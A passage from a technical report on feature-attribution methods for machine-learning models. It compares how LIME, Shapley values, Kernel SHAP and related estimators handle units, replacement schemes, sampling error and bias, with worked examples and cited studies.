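where $v(S)$ is again the output with only the units in $S$ present. For the two refund requests this is $1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$, which is the coefficient of $x_1x_2$ in the classifier's formula. An attribution has no separate place for this number. The Shapley value gives half of it to each sentence, which is why sentence 1 gets $1 - 1/2 = 1/2$.

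Qin and colleagues use words instead of tokens as units because models divide text differently. Llama-2-7B splits "Elements" into two tokens, while Qwen3-8B keeps it whole, so attributions to tokens would be hard to compare between the two. The researchers also vary only the words of a multiple-choice question and its options. One of their questions has 13 such words, which makes 8,192 *masks* (choices of which units to keep), few enough to try them all. Because the surrounding template stays fixed, it receives no attribution, even though changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template switched the model's choice from B to A in the same example.

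### Regions of an image

Most of the evidence about units comes from *LIME* (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published two years before Anchors. LIME removes random sets of regions from an image, records the model's outputs, fits a linear model to them, and uses its coefficients as the attributions. An algorithm usually forms the regions by grouping neighbouring pixels of similar colour, without using any information about the model being explained.

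Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, trained a network to recognize malaria in images of blood cells and tested LIME on it with four algorithms for grouping pixels. For 85 cells the network had correctly classified as infected, they compared LIME's top region with the area a person had marked as relevant. They measured overlap as the shared area divided by the area covered by either one. The overlap was 0.52 with LIME's default algorithm, Quick-Shift, and 0.98 with Compact-Watershed. Tuning Quick-Shift's settings raised its overlap to 0.89.

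The network was the same throughout, so the study shows how much the regions matter, but not which regions are best. Schallner and colleagues tuned the algorithms to agree with the human markings, and agreement with people tests how plausible an explanation is. If the network had relied on a stain at the edge of the slide, regions chosen this way might have hidden it.

The way an image is divided into regions can affect whether LIME reveals a shortcut. RVL-CDIP is a standard collection of 400,000 scanned documents, many of which carry identification codes that give away the type of document. Other researchers had found that classifiers use these codes as a shortcut and lose accuracy when the codes are covered. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (Telnoff, Boros and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LIME would reveal this, using either the boxes that text-recognition software draws around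 pieces of text or regions from SLIC, a common colour-based algorithm. With text boxes, LIME ranked the code first in 15 of 60 documents. With SLIC, it ranked the code among the top five regions in only five of those 15, and the code's average rank in the other ten was about 39. Telnoff and colleagues think that SLIC merged the small code with the background around it. Because the comparison covers only documents where LIME found the code using text boxes, it can't show whether SLIC ever finds a code that the boxes miss.

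They also ran LIME several times on the same document, with new random masks each time, and measured how well the rankings agreed (1 means perfect agreement). Agreement was 0.43 for Quick-Shift, 0.79 for SLIC, 0.93 for the text boxes and 0.98 for a plain grid of 16 rectangles. High agreement is weak evidence that the units are good, because the grid ignores the layout of the page and probably scored high because it has so few regions. Adding a fine grid of 300 cells to the text boxes lowered their score to 0.62.

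In *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations*, Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2024) used LIME to explain why a network classified a photograph as a hyena with 99.5 per cent probability. They varied the number of regions and kept the number of masks at 1,000. With 50 regions, LIME picked out a clear part of the picture. With 100, 150 and 200, the attributions became smaller and more alike, until hardly anything stood out. LIME keeps each region with probability 1/2, so with 200 regions nearly every mask keeps between 75 and 125. No query comes close to the original photograph, and the outputs vary too little to show which regions matter. Sampling the masks differently helps a good deal.

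People can also draw the regions by hand. Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek (2021) built *LIMEcraft* for this because automatic regions often combine parts of different objects and change when the image has a little added noise. The tool also lets people edit a region instead of removing it. In one test on a skin lesion, changing the lesion's colour switched a classifier from one diagnosis at 55 per cent to another at 99.8 per cent. Blacking out the lesion would have shown that the lesion mattered, but not that its colour did. A drawback of drawing regions by hand is that people outline what they already think is important.

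White-box access removes the need to group inputs at this stage. One backward pass computes the output's rate of change with respect to each of the 150,528 input numbers, and it takes about as much computation as a few queries.

### Three kinds of replacement

Let $x_S$ be the kept part of the input and $\bar S$ the set of removed units. The simplest replacement is a fixed *baseline* $b$, such as a black image or a row of average values:

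$$v_{\text{base}}(S) = f(x_S;\, b_{\bar S}).$$

A *marginal* replacement takes the removed values from a random example $Z$ in the data, whatever the kept values are, and averages the output over many examples:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S;\, Z_{\bar S})\bigr].$$

A *conditional* replacement uses only examples that agree with the kept values:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S;\, Z_{\bar S}) \,\big|\, Z_S = x_S\bigr].$$

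A baseline takes one query per mask. With 100 random examples per mask, 1,000 masks take 100,000 queries.

No baseline value means "absent". If the baseline is black, black pixels can never get credit, because replacing them changes nothing. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* describes a linear model with gender among its inputs and a baseline of all zeros. Being male gets a Shapley value of 0 if the data record men as 0, but −10 if they record men as 1, even for the same man with the same prediction. An average baseline avoids this, but then the replacement is a person who is half male and half female. Rashid and colleagues found that the choice of replacement also matters for images. They divided a photograph of a bird into 84 regions and replaced random sets of them. Painting those regions black gave outputs across the whole range, while filling each one with its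 own average colour, LIME's default, left most outputs near the top.

Marginal replacement uses real values but can combine them in impossible ways. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) gives an example from census data, where a record that keeps the value "never married" may receive the value "husband" from another record. The resulting input is *off-distribution*, meaning unlike anything in the data, and conditional replacement would never produce it.

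### Two features that are always equal

Suppose two features are always equal, each is 0 or 1 with probability 1/2, and the model outputs the first and ignores the second. For the input (1, 1), the model outputs 1. Its average output is 1/2, so the difference to divide between the two features is 1/2.

| Features kept | Inputs averaged under marginal replacement | Marginal value | Conditional value |
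| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | (0, 0) and (1, 1) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| first | (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| second | (0, 1) and (1, 1) | 1/2 | 1 |
| both | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

The two methods differ only when the second feature alone is kept. Marginal replacement gives the first feature a random value, so the average output stays at 1/2. Conditional replacement sets the first feature to 1, because it is always 1 when the second is, so the output is 1. Averaging over the two orders in which the features can be added gives marginal Shapley values of 0.5 for the first feature and 0 for the second, and conditional values of 0.25 for each.

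A second model outputs the second feature and ignores the first. On real data it behaves exactly like the first model. Its conditional values are also 0.25 and 0.25, so they are the same for both models. Its marginal values are 0 and 0.5, which differ from the first model's only because they depend on the outputs at (1, 0) and (0, 1), inputs that never occur.

Real data do not constrain those outputs. The model $11x_1 - 10x_2$ also outputs 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 1), yet its marginal Shapley values are 5.5 and −5. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) make the general point in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold* that whenever features obey an exact relation, one can add a multiple of that relation to a model without changing any output on real data. A method that uses only realistic inputs therefore gives the same explanation for all these models. To distinguish them, a method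 must use their outputs on unrealistic inputs, which have no effect in use.

People disagree about whether marginal or conditional replacement is worse. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that marginal replacement is the right concept because dropping a feature means intervening on the model's input, which breaks the feature's connection with the others. Conditional values can also credit a feature that the model never receives. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* describes a mortality model that did not use body mass index. Conditional values still ranked body mass index as important because it is correlated with arm circumference and blood pressure, which the model did use.

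Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The two versions made the same prediction on 98.5 per cent of the data. The marginal value for sex, averaged over the data, dropped to zero in the second version, while the conditional values stayed similar. The zero is reasonable if the question is which field the network reads, but it would mislead someone who wants to know whether the network still treats men and women differently, since it can work out a person's sex from a field that says "husband". More generally, a developer can shape a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs so that an explanation misrepresents its behaviour on real ones.

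According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), marginal values describe what happens if somebody forces a feature to change, while conditional values describe what one learns from observing it. The paper says every paper that reports Shapley values should state which kind it computed. That would help readers, but it doesn't solve the problem with $11x_1 - 10x_2$, where few people would want even the marginal values.

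### How far each kind of replacement can mislead

Frye and colleagues also ran a test with a known right answer. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. In 99 per cent of the points, every feature was a noisy reading of the same hidden bit. In the rest, the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite bit. A standard outlier detector classified every point correctly. Because the first five features make a point an outlier, they should get the five largest Shapley values. Marginal values did not rank them this way in a quarter of cases with very little noise and in two-thirds with the most noise. Conditional values failed far less often. The marginal values failed because the method combines features from different points, and combining two normal points with opposite bits creates an artificial outlier. The values therefore reflected the detector's response to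 these artificial outliers.

However, the test favors conditional values in two ways. These outliers are unusual because they break a correlation, and marginal replacement routinely breaks correlations. Frye and colleagues also wrote the formula that generated the data, so they could draw exact conditional samples.

With real data, nobody knows the conditional distribution. The obvious estimate averages the model's output over the examples that match the kept values, but if one kept value is a height of 5.879 feet, the only match may be the person in question. In *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) recall that if every value is unique in this way, keeping any feature leaves the original example as the only match, so the estimate equals the original output. The first feature added therefore gets all the credit,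 and since each feature comes first equally often, all features get the same Shapley value, whatever the model does.

The usual remedy is a second model, which either generates realistic replacements or predicts the average output directly from the kept values. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) treats this extra modelling as a serious problem for conditional values, as off-distribution inputs are for marginal ones. Yeh and colleagues estimate that conditional sampling takes 10 to 100 queries per mask. They also prove that a second model that predicts the average output gives exactly the flawed estimate from matching examples if it fits the dataset perfectly. In practice the fit is imperfect, and the explanation then depends on how the second model was trained.

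Some researchers have looked for a compromise. Yeh and colleagues multiply the model's output by the probability density of the input, so that unrealistic inputs carry little weight. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, object that this explains the product rather than the model. If the model is $e^{x_1^2/2}$ and the two features are independent standard normals, the density cancels the dependence on $x_1$, so the product depends only on $x_2$, which the model ignores. Taufiq and colleagues instead propose making marginal replacements and discarding the unrealistic results. This reduces the credit that unused features get from correlations, but it needs a second model to recognize realistic inputs, and it doesn't solve the problem in the example of the two equal features. If only (0, 0) and (1, 1) count as realistic, keeping the second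 feature at 1 leaves only (1, 1), and the Shapley values are again 0.25 each.

The choice of replacement also affects the people who read the explanations. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight kinds of Shapley value that differed in what replaced the removed features. Thirty-seven analysts, some of them professional fraud reviewers, made 3,735 decisions about whether cases were risky, either with one of the eight or with no explanation. No version reliably improved their accuracy. Three made them more confident, raising the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58 per cent (conditional values), 55 per cent (replacements from counterfactuals) and 49 per cent (an average baseline). Analysts found a zero baseline confusing, and found explanations clearest when each removed feature got an independent random value from the data, the version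 that least reflects how features go together.

The analysts judged the cases, not the model, so the study doesn't show which version is most faithful. To produce explanations quickly, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues trained networks to predict the Shapley values, and the networks' accuracy varied between versions. The network for marginal values agreed with a slower reference calculation on the most important feature 80 per cent of the time, compared with only 63 per cent for conditional values. Some of the difference between versions may therefore come from the networks' errors. Still, the analysts became more confident without becoming more accurate, which is a reason to be careful with any of the versions.

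### Removing words from a language model's input

With text and images, people mostly use fixed replacements, such as a black patch or a special mask token, that may never have appeared in the model's training data. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that this is a problem because people expect an explanation to reflect what a model learned from data. Suppose a model is trained to judge the sentiment of single words, and a method explains a judgement by replacing the word with a mask token and comparing the outputs. The mask token never appeared in this training, so the model's output for it depends largely on things like its random initial weights. Hase and colleagues are not convinced by another common complaint, that when confidence drops, nobody knows whether the cause was lost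 information or a strange input. They reply that for a given trained model, the replacement did cause the drop.

To see which replacements disturb models most, researchers trained ten copies each of two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on two classification tasks. They then removed a random 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the tokens in five ways and measured the loss of accuracy. Accuracy fell least when they inserted a mask token or changed the model's attention mask so that it ignored the removed tokens. Setting a token's internal vector to zero was up to 10.5 points worse than using the mask token, and deleting tokens was up to 4.7 points worse than changing the attention mask. Filling the gaps with plausible words from another language model, and averaging over them, was often more than 10 points worse than the best method.

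That last result is odd, since plausible words should make the most realistic inputs. Hase and colleagues treat lost accuracy as a sign that an input is off-distribution, but a plausible word can also change the right answer. If "moving" replaces "dull" in a film review, a model that then calls the review positive is working properly.

Someone who can only send text to a model can't change its attention mask or internal vectors, and models that generate text from left to right usually have no mask token. That leaves deleting words or replacing them with other words, and neither was among the two best methods.

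The strongest remedy needs even more access, because it involves retraining the model. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of each training example with most of its tokens removed, so that such inputs were no longer new to the model. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, but raised it by up to 22.9 points on inputs with removed tokens. The differences between the ways of removing tokens almost disappeared. But this remedy can't be used to explain an existing model, because retraining produces a different one.

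Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, try to correct the outputs instead. In their example, a network correctly classified a brain scan as containing a tumour, but its answer changed to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant parts and left the tumour visible. An attribution from such outputs would attribute the diagnosis to the background. They correct the model's class scores with a linear function, fitted so that predictions on masked inputs match the original predictions on whole ones. With two classes, this function has only six parameters. On medical images, text and tables, it consistently reduced the bias and often did as well as retraining or better.

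This needs grey-box access to the class scores. Another weakness is that the fitting pushes the adjusted model towards its original answer even when the mask covers the tumour itself, and the attributions then describe the adjusted model rather than the original.

### Comparing search methods at equal cost

Once the units and their replacement are chosen, finding the best mask is a search problem. Hase and colleagues compared eight search methods, allowing each about 1,000 forward and backward passes per explanation. They scored the results on two measures. *Sufficiency* is the drop in the model's confidence when only the chosen tokens remain, so lower is better. *Comprehensiveness* is the drop when the chosen tokens are removed, so higher is better. The scores below are in percentage points, for ordinarily trained models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages.

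| Method | Needs gradients | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parallel local search | no | −1.2 | 72.8 |
| Random search | no | −0.6 | 55.8 |
| LIME | no | 2.2 | 52.0 |
| Ordered search | no | 0.1 | 51.6 |
| Taylor search | yes | 6.0 | 46.3 |
| Gradient search | yes | 5.1 | 30.0 |
| Anchors | no | 12.0 | 29.9 |
| Integrated gradients | yes | 20.8 | 16.8 |

Random search tries random masks and keeps the best. Parallel local search, which Hase and colleagues introduced, starts from ten random masks, makes small changes to each, and keeps a change only if the score improves. It was the only method that consistently beat random search across the datasets. LIME did worse than random search on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, by up to 21.5 points. The three gradient-based methods also did worse in almost every comparison, so white-box access was no advantage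 here.

The comparison somewhat favored the search methods other than Anchors, though, because they looked directly for masks with good scores. LIME and integrated gradients (which averages gradients along a path from a baseline to the input) rank tokens without using the scores. Every score also came from inputs with tokens missing, so it depended on how the model handled those inputs. After the special training, random search's comprehensiveness fell by up to 24 points. Hase and colleagues think high scores are easier to get on off-distribution inputs because a search can find token sets that push the model's confidence to 0 or 1; a better search will find more of these sets.

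## Sampling on a budget and fitting a simple model

A text of 50 sentences has $2^{50}$ masks, about 1.1 quadrillion. An exact Shapley value depends on the model's output for all of them, far too many to query. In practice, people query the model on a few hundred or a few thousand random masks, fit a simple formula to the outputs, and use its coefficients as the explanation. The formula is called a *surrogate* because it imitates the original model.

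### How LIME builds an explanation

LIME, the method behind most of the tests on image regions, works in four steps:

1. Draw random masks, keeping each unit with probability 1/2.
2. Query the model on each masked input and record the output. This is usually the probability of one class, which takes grey-box access, but plain 0s and 1s also work.
3. Weight each mask by how close it is to the original input.
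4. Fit a linear surrogate in which the closest masks count most, and report its coefficients.

Let $z_i = 1$ if a mask keeps unit $i$ and 0 if it removes it, and let $r$ be the number of units it removes. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, write the weight of a mask as

$$\pi(z) = e^{-r/\sigma^2}.$$

The fit then chooses the coefficients $a_0, a_1, \dots, a_n$ that minimize

$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\Bigl(f(z) - a_0 - \sum_i a_i z_i\Bigr)^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i^2.$$

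The last term penalizes large coefficients. A smaller *kernel width* $\sigma$ makes the explanation more local. With $\sigma = 0.75$, each removed unit multiplies the weight by about 0.17, so a mask that removes three units has about 0.5% of the weight of a mask that removes none.

Tan and colleagues show that, given unlimited masks, weighting them this way has the same effect as giving them all equal weight but keeping each unit with probability

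$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-1/\sigma^2}}.$$

Choosing a kernel width therefore amounts to choosing how much of the input the masks typically keep.

Suppose we fit the simple model to the refund classifier with unlimited masks and no penalty. The masks keep each sentence independently of the others, so the coefficient of sentence 1 is the average output with that sentence minus the average output without it. The output is always 1 when sentence 1 is kept, and otherwise it is 1 only if sentence 2 is kept, which happens with probability $p$. The coefficient is therefore $1-p$. Sentence 2 has the same coefficient, and sentence 3 has a coefficient of 0.

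| Probability of keeping a sentence | Kernel width | Coefficient of sentences 1 and 2 | $R^2$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | very large | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| 0.9999999 | 0.25 | 0.0000001 | almost 0 |

$R^2$ is the share of the variation in the outputs that the surrogate reproduces. It is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a surrogate that does no better than a constant. Raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.9 makes the coefficients five times smaller, even though the classifier, the text and the method of removing sentences are the same.

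The scores from the start of the report can all be derived from these coefficients. As $p$ approaches 1, the coefficients approach the leave-one-out scores, 0, 0, 0. As $p$ approaches 0, they approach the scores for adding each sentence alone to an empty text, 1, 1, 0. The Shapley value is the average of the coefficient over all $p$ from 0 to 1. To see why, suppose each sentence arrives at a random time between 0 and 1, which puts the sentences in a random order. When a sentence arrives at time $p$, each of the others is already there with probability $p$, so its average contribution is the coefficient for that $p$. For the first two sentences, that coefficient is $1-p$, which averages to 1/2 over all arrival times.

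### Random error and bias

*Random error* is the difference between one run's result and the result the same method would give with unlimited queries. *Bias* is the difference between that unlimited-query result and the quantity the method is meant to estimate. More queries reduce random error but not bias.

At $p = 0.9$, only one mask in a hundred removes both refund requests, and those are the only masks that give a 0. A run of 100 masks has a 37 per cent chance of including none of them. Every output is then 1, all the coefficients are 0, and no sentence appears to matter. With 1,000 masks, the chance of this falls to about 1 in 23,000, but the extra masks only bring the coefficient closer to 0.1. If the goal is to estimate the Shapley value of 0.5, the remaining 0.4 is bias, but 0.1 is the right answer if the goal is to measure how much a sentence matters in texts that have lost about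 a tenth of their sentences.

Random error can be large in practice. Tan and colleagues ran LIME on each of 100 photographs with ten different *random seeds*, the numbers that determine which random masks a program draws, and compared the 20 highest-ranked regions. At LIME's default width for images, 0.25, the overlap between runs was about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 masks, so two runs shared about 11 of their 20 top regions. For one photograph, the overlap was below 0.4 with 16,384 masks.

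The cause is a mismatch between steps 1 and 3. If an image has 20 regions, a typical mask removes ten of them, and at a width of 0.25 that mask gets a weight of about $10^{-70}$. Only one mask in 50,000 removes one region or none. Nearly all the queries therefore have almost no effect on the fit, so the penalty dominates and the coefficients end up close to 0. $R^2$ was also close to 0 in these tests.

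To fix this, Tan and colleagues draw the masks near the original, using the higher $p$ from their formula, and weight them equally. At a width of 0.25, this gave stable explanations with 200 to 400 masks. However, the formula then keeps each region with probability 0.9999999, so 400 masks of a 20-region image would almost certainly all be the untouched image. The fit would give the same answer every time without explaining anything. The results at larger widths are better evidence for the method, which also needed fewer masks than LIME there for the same stability.

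Tan and colleagues' theoretical analysis also doesn't establish their conclusion that LIME needs exponentially more masks than their version. They compare upper bounds on the number of masks each method needs for a given accuracy, and LIME might need far fewer than its bound.

Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, compared the effects of changing the seed and changing the number of regions, using 1,735 photographs and four classifiers. They scored each explanation by adding the highest-ranked pixels to a blank image and recording how quickly the class probability rose. Changing the number of regions moved the average score 130.5 times as much as changing the seed. The seed may still matter for a single photograph, because averaging over 1,735 photographs shrinks independent random errors about 42-fold but leaves intact any shift that affects all the photographs alike. Bansal and colleagues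 warn that the average scores hide how much individual explanations change.

Two studies varied the kernel width on tables of data. In one, *S-LIME* (Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues, 2022) explained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on a dataset about wine. LIME's default width for tables is 0.75. At 0.1, every coefficient was 0 because almost all the weight was on the original example, leaving nothing to fit. At 100, the features came out in a different order than at 0.75. For the two examples whose fit the paper plots, the surrogate accounted for at most 60 per cent of the variation in the outputs at any width.

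Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, trained a random forest on 800 of the 1,000 applicants in a German credit dataset and explained its predictions for the other 200. They first set the width to the median distance between applicants, a common rule of thumb. When they halved it, 20% of the coefficients changed sign, so a feature that had counted for an applicant now counted against them, or the reverse. Some of these changes may be random error, since the paper doesn't report how many signs change between two runs at the same width, and some of the coefficients may have been close to 0 to begin with. Still, neither width is better justified than the other, and an applicant would normally see only one of the two explanations.

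Gaudel and colleagues' solution is to fade units instead of removing them. With a small width, each region of an image might keep between 90 and 100 per cent of its brightness. As the width shrinks, the coefficients approach the gradient of the output with respect to the units, so the method doesn't break down. Fading doesn't work for text, because a word can't be 90 per cent present. A random forest's output stays flat and then jumps, so its gradient is 0 almost everywhere. If a model does have a useful gradient, someone with white-box access can compute it in a single backward pass.

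Even an exact Shapley value can measure something other than what a person wants to know. Suppose a lender's model scores existing customers by their income and new customers by their savings. Income, savings and customer status are independent, and half of all applicants are new. One existing customer has savings that would add 8 points more than average to a new customer's score. Those savings have no effect on the existing customer's score, but with marginal replacement their exact Shapley value is 2 points. Savings come before customer status in half of the orders, and in those orders half of the replacement values make the customer new, so the value is $8 \times \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = 2$.

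Amoukou and Brunel prove a general version of this for models that use different linear formulas in different regions, a class that includes many neural networks. They also find that LIME assigns importance to features that make no difference locally, which they consider a flaw. It would mislead the customer who asks whether saving more would have raised their score. A feature that never affects the output still gets a Shapley value of 0, so the problem is limited to features that affect the output for other inputs.

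### Kernel SHAP

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced Kernel SHAP in 2017. It also fits a linear surrogate to random masks, but without a penalty or a kernel width to choose. It gives a mask that keeps $s$ of the $n$ units the weight

$$w(s) = \frac{1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)}$$

and requires the coefficients to add up to the difference between the output for the full input and the output for the empty one. Subject to that condition, it minimizes

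$$\sum_{0<|S|<n} w(|S|)\Bigl(v(S) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i\Bigr)^2.$$

If the sum covers all the masks, the best coefficients $\phi_i$ are exactly the Shapley values, by a theorem from 1988. For the refund text, $w(1) = w(2) = 1/6$, so all six masks between empty and full have equal weight. The best coefficients are 1/2, 1/2 and 0.

| Sentences kept | Output | Surrogate's prediction |
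| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 0.5 |

The surrogate is off by 0.5 on four of the six masks, but its coefficients are still exactly the Shapley values. The theorem holds for every model, however badly a linear formula fits it. With Kernel SHAP, a poor fit therefore doesn't bias the Shapley values, but it does make them unreliable for predicting the model's outputs.

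With 50 sentences there are too many masks to query them all, so Kernel SHAP draws a random sample, choosing each mask with probability proportional to $w$. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, point out that this choice is a heuristic. The theorem requires the weights $w$ in the sum, but it doesn't establish that they are the best sampling probabilities. With 50 sentences, about 23 per cent of the queries go to masks that keep only one sentence or all but one.

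Musco and Witter's alternative, Leverage SHAP, picks a size between 1 and $n-1$ at random, with every size equally likely, then picks a random mask of that size. Only 4 per cent of its masks keep one sentence or all but one. It corrects for the changed probabilities when fitting the model. The name comes from the *leverage score*, a statistical measure of how much one data point can affect a linear fit. These scores are the same for all masks of a given size, and every size has the same total.

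Musco and Witter prove that on the order of $n\log n + n/\varepsilon$ queries are enough, at any fixed level of confidence, to make the surrogate's squared error at most $1+\varepsilon$ times the smallest possible. How close the coefficients are to the true Shapley values depends on how well a linear formula can fit the model. If the model adds up a separate effect for each unit, the fit is perfect and the coefficients equal the Shapley values. The more the units interact, the more queries a given accuracy takes, and Musco and Witter saw this in experiments with every regression-based method they tried.

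On eight standard datasets, Leverage SHAP had on average about half the squared error of the version of Kernel SHAP in the widely used SHAP library. Squared random error usually halves when the number of queries doubles, so the library's version would need roughly twice as many queries to match Leverage SHAP. On the hardest dataset, with ten queries per unit, the mean squared errors correspond to 34 per cent of the overall size of the true values for plain Kernel SHAP, 15 per cent for the library's version and 12 per cent for Leverage SHAP.

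Musco and Witter needed the true Shapley values to measure these errors, so they used models made of decision trees, for which a program can compute exact values quickly from the trees' structure. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) lists similar exact methods for linear models, Gaussian processes and several other types. With white-box access to one of these models, sampling is unnecessary. Ordinary deep networks have no such shortcut, so someone who wants Shapley values has to sample even with access to the weights.

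### Querying in pairs

The largest saving comes from paired sampling. Whenever a program queries a mask, it also queries the opposite mask, which keeps only the units the first one removes. In Musco and Witter's experiments, pairing cut the squared error to a quarter or less for the same number of queries. Both Leverage SHAP and the library's Kernel SHAP use it.

For years nobody had a general explanation of why pairing opposite masks works so well. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* explains it by showing that Shapley values depend only on the differences $v(S) - v(N\setminus S)$ between the outputs for opposite masks. If opposite masks always gave the same output, each unit's contribution in one order would cancel its contribution in the reverse order, and all the Shapley values would be 0. Any part of the output that opposite masks share therefore has no effect on the Shapley values,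 and pairing filters it out.

Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) prove in *PolySHAP* that paired Kernel SHAP gives the same result as a surrogate with an extra term for every pair of units, without the need to fit those terms. Paired queries can therefore give exact Shapley values if units in a model interact only two at a time, as in the refund classifier. For 50 sentences, 49 suitably chosen pairs of masks are enough. With the full and the empty text, that makes 100 queries instead of 1.1 quadrillion. If three or more units interact, the result is only an estimate, and you can't tell this from a single run.

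OddSHAP, the method in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, deals with this by adding terms for interactions among three or more units. Fifty units have 19,600 sets of three, so OddSHAP first fits a quick surrogate made of decision trees to find the interactions that seem to matter. With about 100 queries per unit, it had a lower squared error than Leverage SHAP on all eight of the paper's test problems. The reduction ranged from a factor of 1.7 for a language model that classified short texts to a factor of several hundred for one table of data.

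### Assuming that most interactions don't matter

Shapley values do not score joint effects, such as the one in "green hand", separately. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) looks for these effects directly, in inputs of up to about 1,000 units. In "Her acting never fails to impress", for example, methods that score single words give both "never" and "fails" a positive score, although these words are positive only together.

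SPEX writes the model's output as a sum of terms, one for each possible group of units. Let $\chi_i$ be $-1$ if unit $i$ is present and $1$ if it is absent. The refund classifier then becomes

$$f = \tfrac34 - \tfrac14\chi_1 - \tfrac14\chi_2 - \tfrac14\chi_1\chi_2.$$

This is its *Fourier* form, and any function of masks has one. A text of three sentences has eight possible terms, and four are non-zero here. If the same two requests were in a text of 50 sentences, four terms out of 1.1 quadrillion would be non-zero. SPEX assumes that real models are similar, with a few terms accounting for most of the output.

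The masks follow a pattern that sorts the terms into 256 groups, so that the outputs give only each group's total. If few terms are large, most groups contain at most one large term. SPEX then repeats the queries with some units switched between present and absent. Switching a unit reverses the sign of every term that contains it, so the pattern of reversals shows which units are in the large term. To read these patterns despite noise, SPEX uses an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages sent over bad connections.

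In one test, Kang and colleagues changed the trolley problem so that the trolley was heading away from the five people, and asked GPT-4o mini whether it was true or false that one should not pull the lever. The model answered wrongly 92.1 per cent of the time. Shapley values attributed the error mainly to the word "trolley". SPEX found a harmful combination of four words, the two occurrences of "trolley" plus "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle. The analysis used only queries and output scores.

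Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail without sparsity, such as when many small interactions matter. Suppose a model scores a 100-sentence document by how many pairs of sentences contradict each other. Each of the 256 groups would contain about 19 of the 4,950 pairs, so SPEX could no longer separate the effects of individual pairs.

SPEX also needs many queries, about 20,000 for 100 units according to *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025). The ProxySPEX method reaches the same $R^2$ with about a tenth as many by also assuming that a large interaction comes with smaller ones among the same units. The refund classifier fits this assumption, because it has a term for sentences 1 and 2 together and a term for each alone. Butler and colleagues checked the assumption on 20 inputs from two tasks, judging the sentiment of film reviews and matching captions to images. For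 the most important interactions, more than 80 per cent of the groups formed by leaving out one unit were also important. But they used SPEX to find these interactions, so the check couldn't include any that SPEX misses.

ProxySPEX queries the model on random masks and fits *gradient boosted trees*, a series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. It then converts the trees to Fourier form and keeps the largest terms, about 200 in the paper's tests. Each tree splits on whichever unit helps most at that point, so it easily finds an interaction if one of the interacting units also matters alone.

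The model on which Anchors failed is an example of what this can miss. Its output is 1 if exactly one of two units is present, so neither unit has any effect on average. Its Fourier form, $\tfrac12 - \tfrac12\chi_1\chi_2$, has only a constant and one pair, and SPEX can find the pair because there are so few terms. ProxySPEX may not, because neither unit looks useful for a tree's first split, and boosted trees did badly on functions with this kind of structure in Butler and colleagues' simulations.

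Fitting the trees takes time too, so ProxySPEX as a whole was three to five times faster than SPEX rather than ten. It may offer no gain to someone who wants only Shapley values, since *PolySHAP* reports that it beats Kernel SHAP only below about five queries per unit and does about equally well above that. Shapley values read off the trees are also biased, so some error remains even with unlimited queries unless the original model is itself a set of trees of the same kind. Using the recorded outputs to estimate what the trees got wrong can correct for this. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* compared eleven methods and found an average rank of 2.6 for the corrected version and 5.0 for the uncorrected one.

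### Setting a budget

With 12 units or fewer, the simplest solution is to query every mask. That takes at most 4,096 queries and leaves no random error if the model always gives the same output for the same input. A language model that samples its text can give different outputs for the same input, which adds noise.

For a text of 50 sentences, a reasonable procedure is as follows.

1. Write down the units, the replacement, and the quantity wanted, such as Shapley values or LIME coefficients at a particular $p$.
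2. Set aside about 200 random masks and their outputs for testing, and don't use them in any fit.
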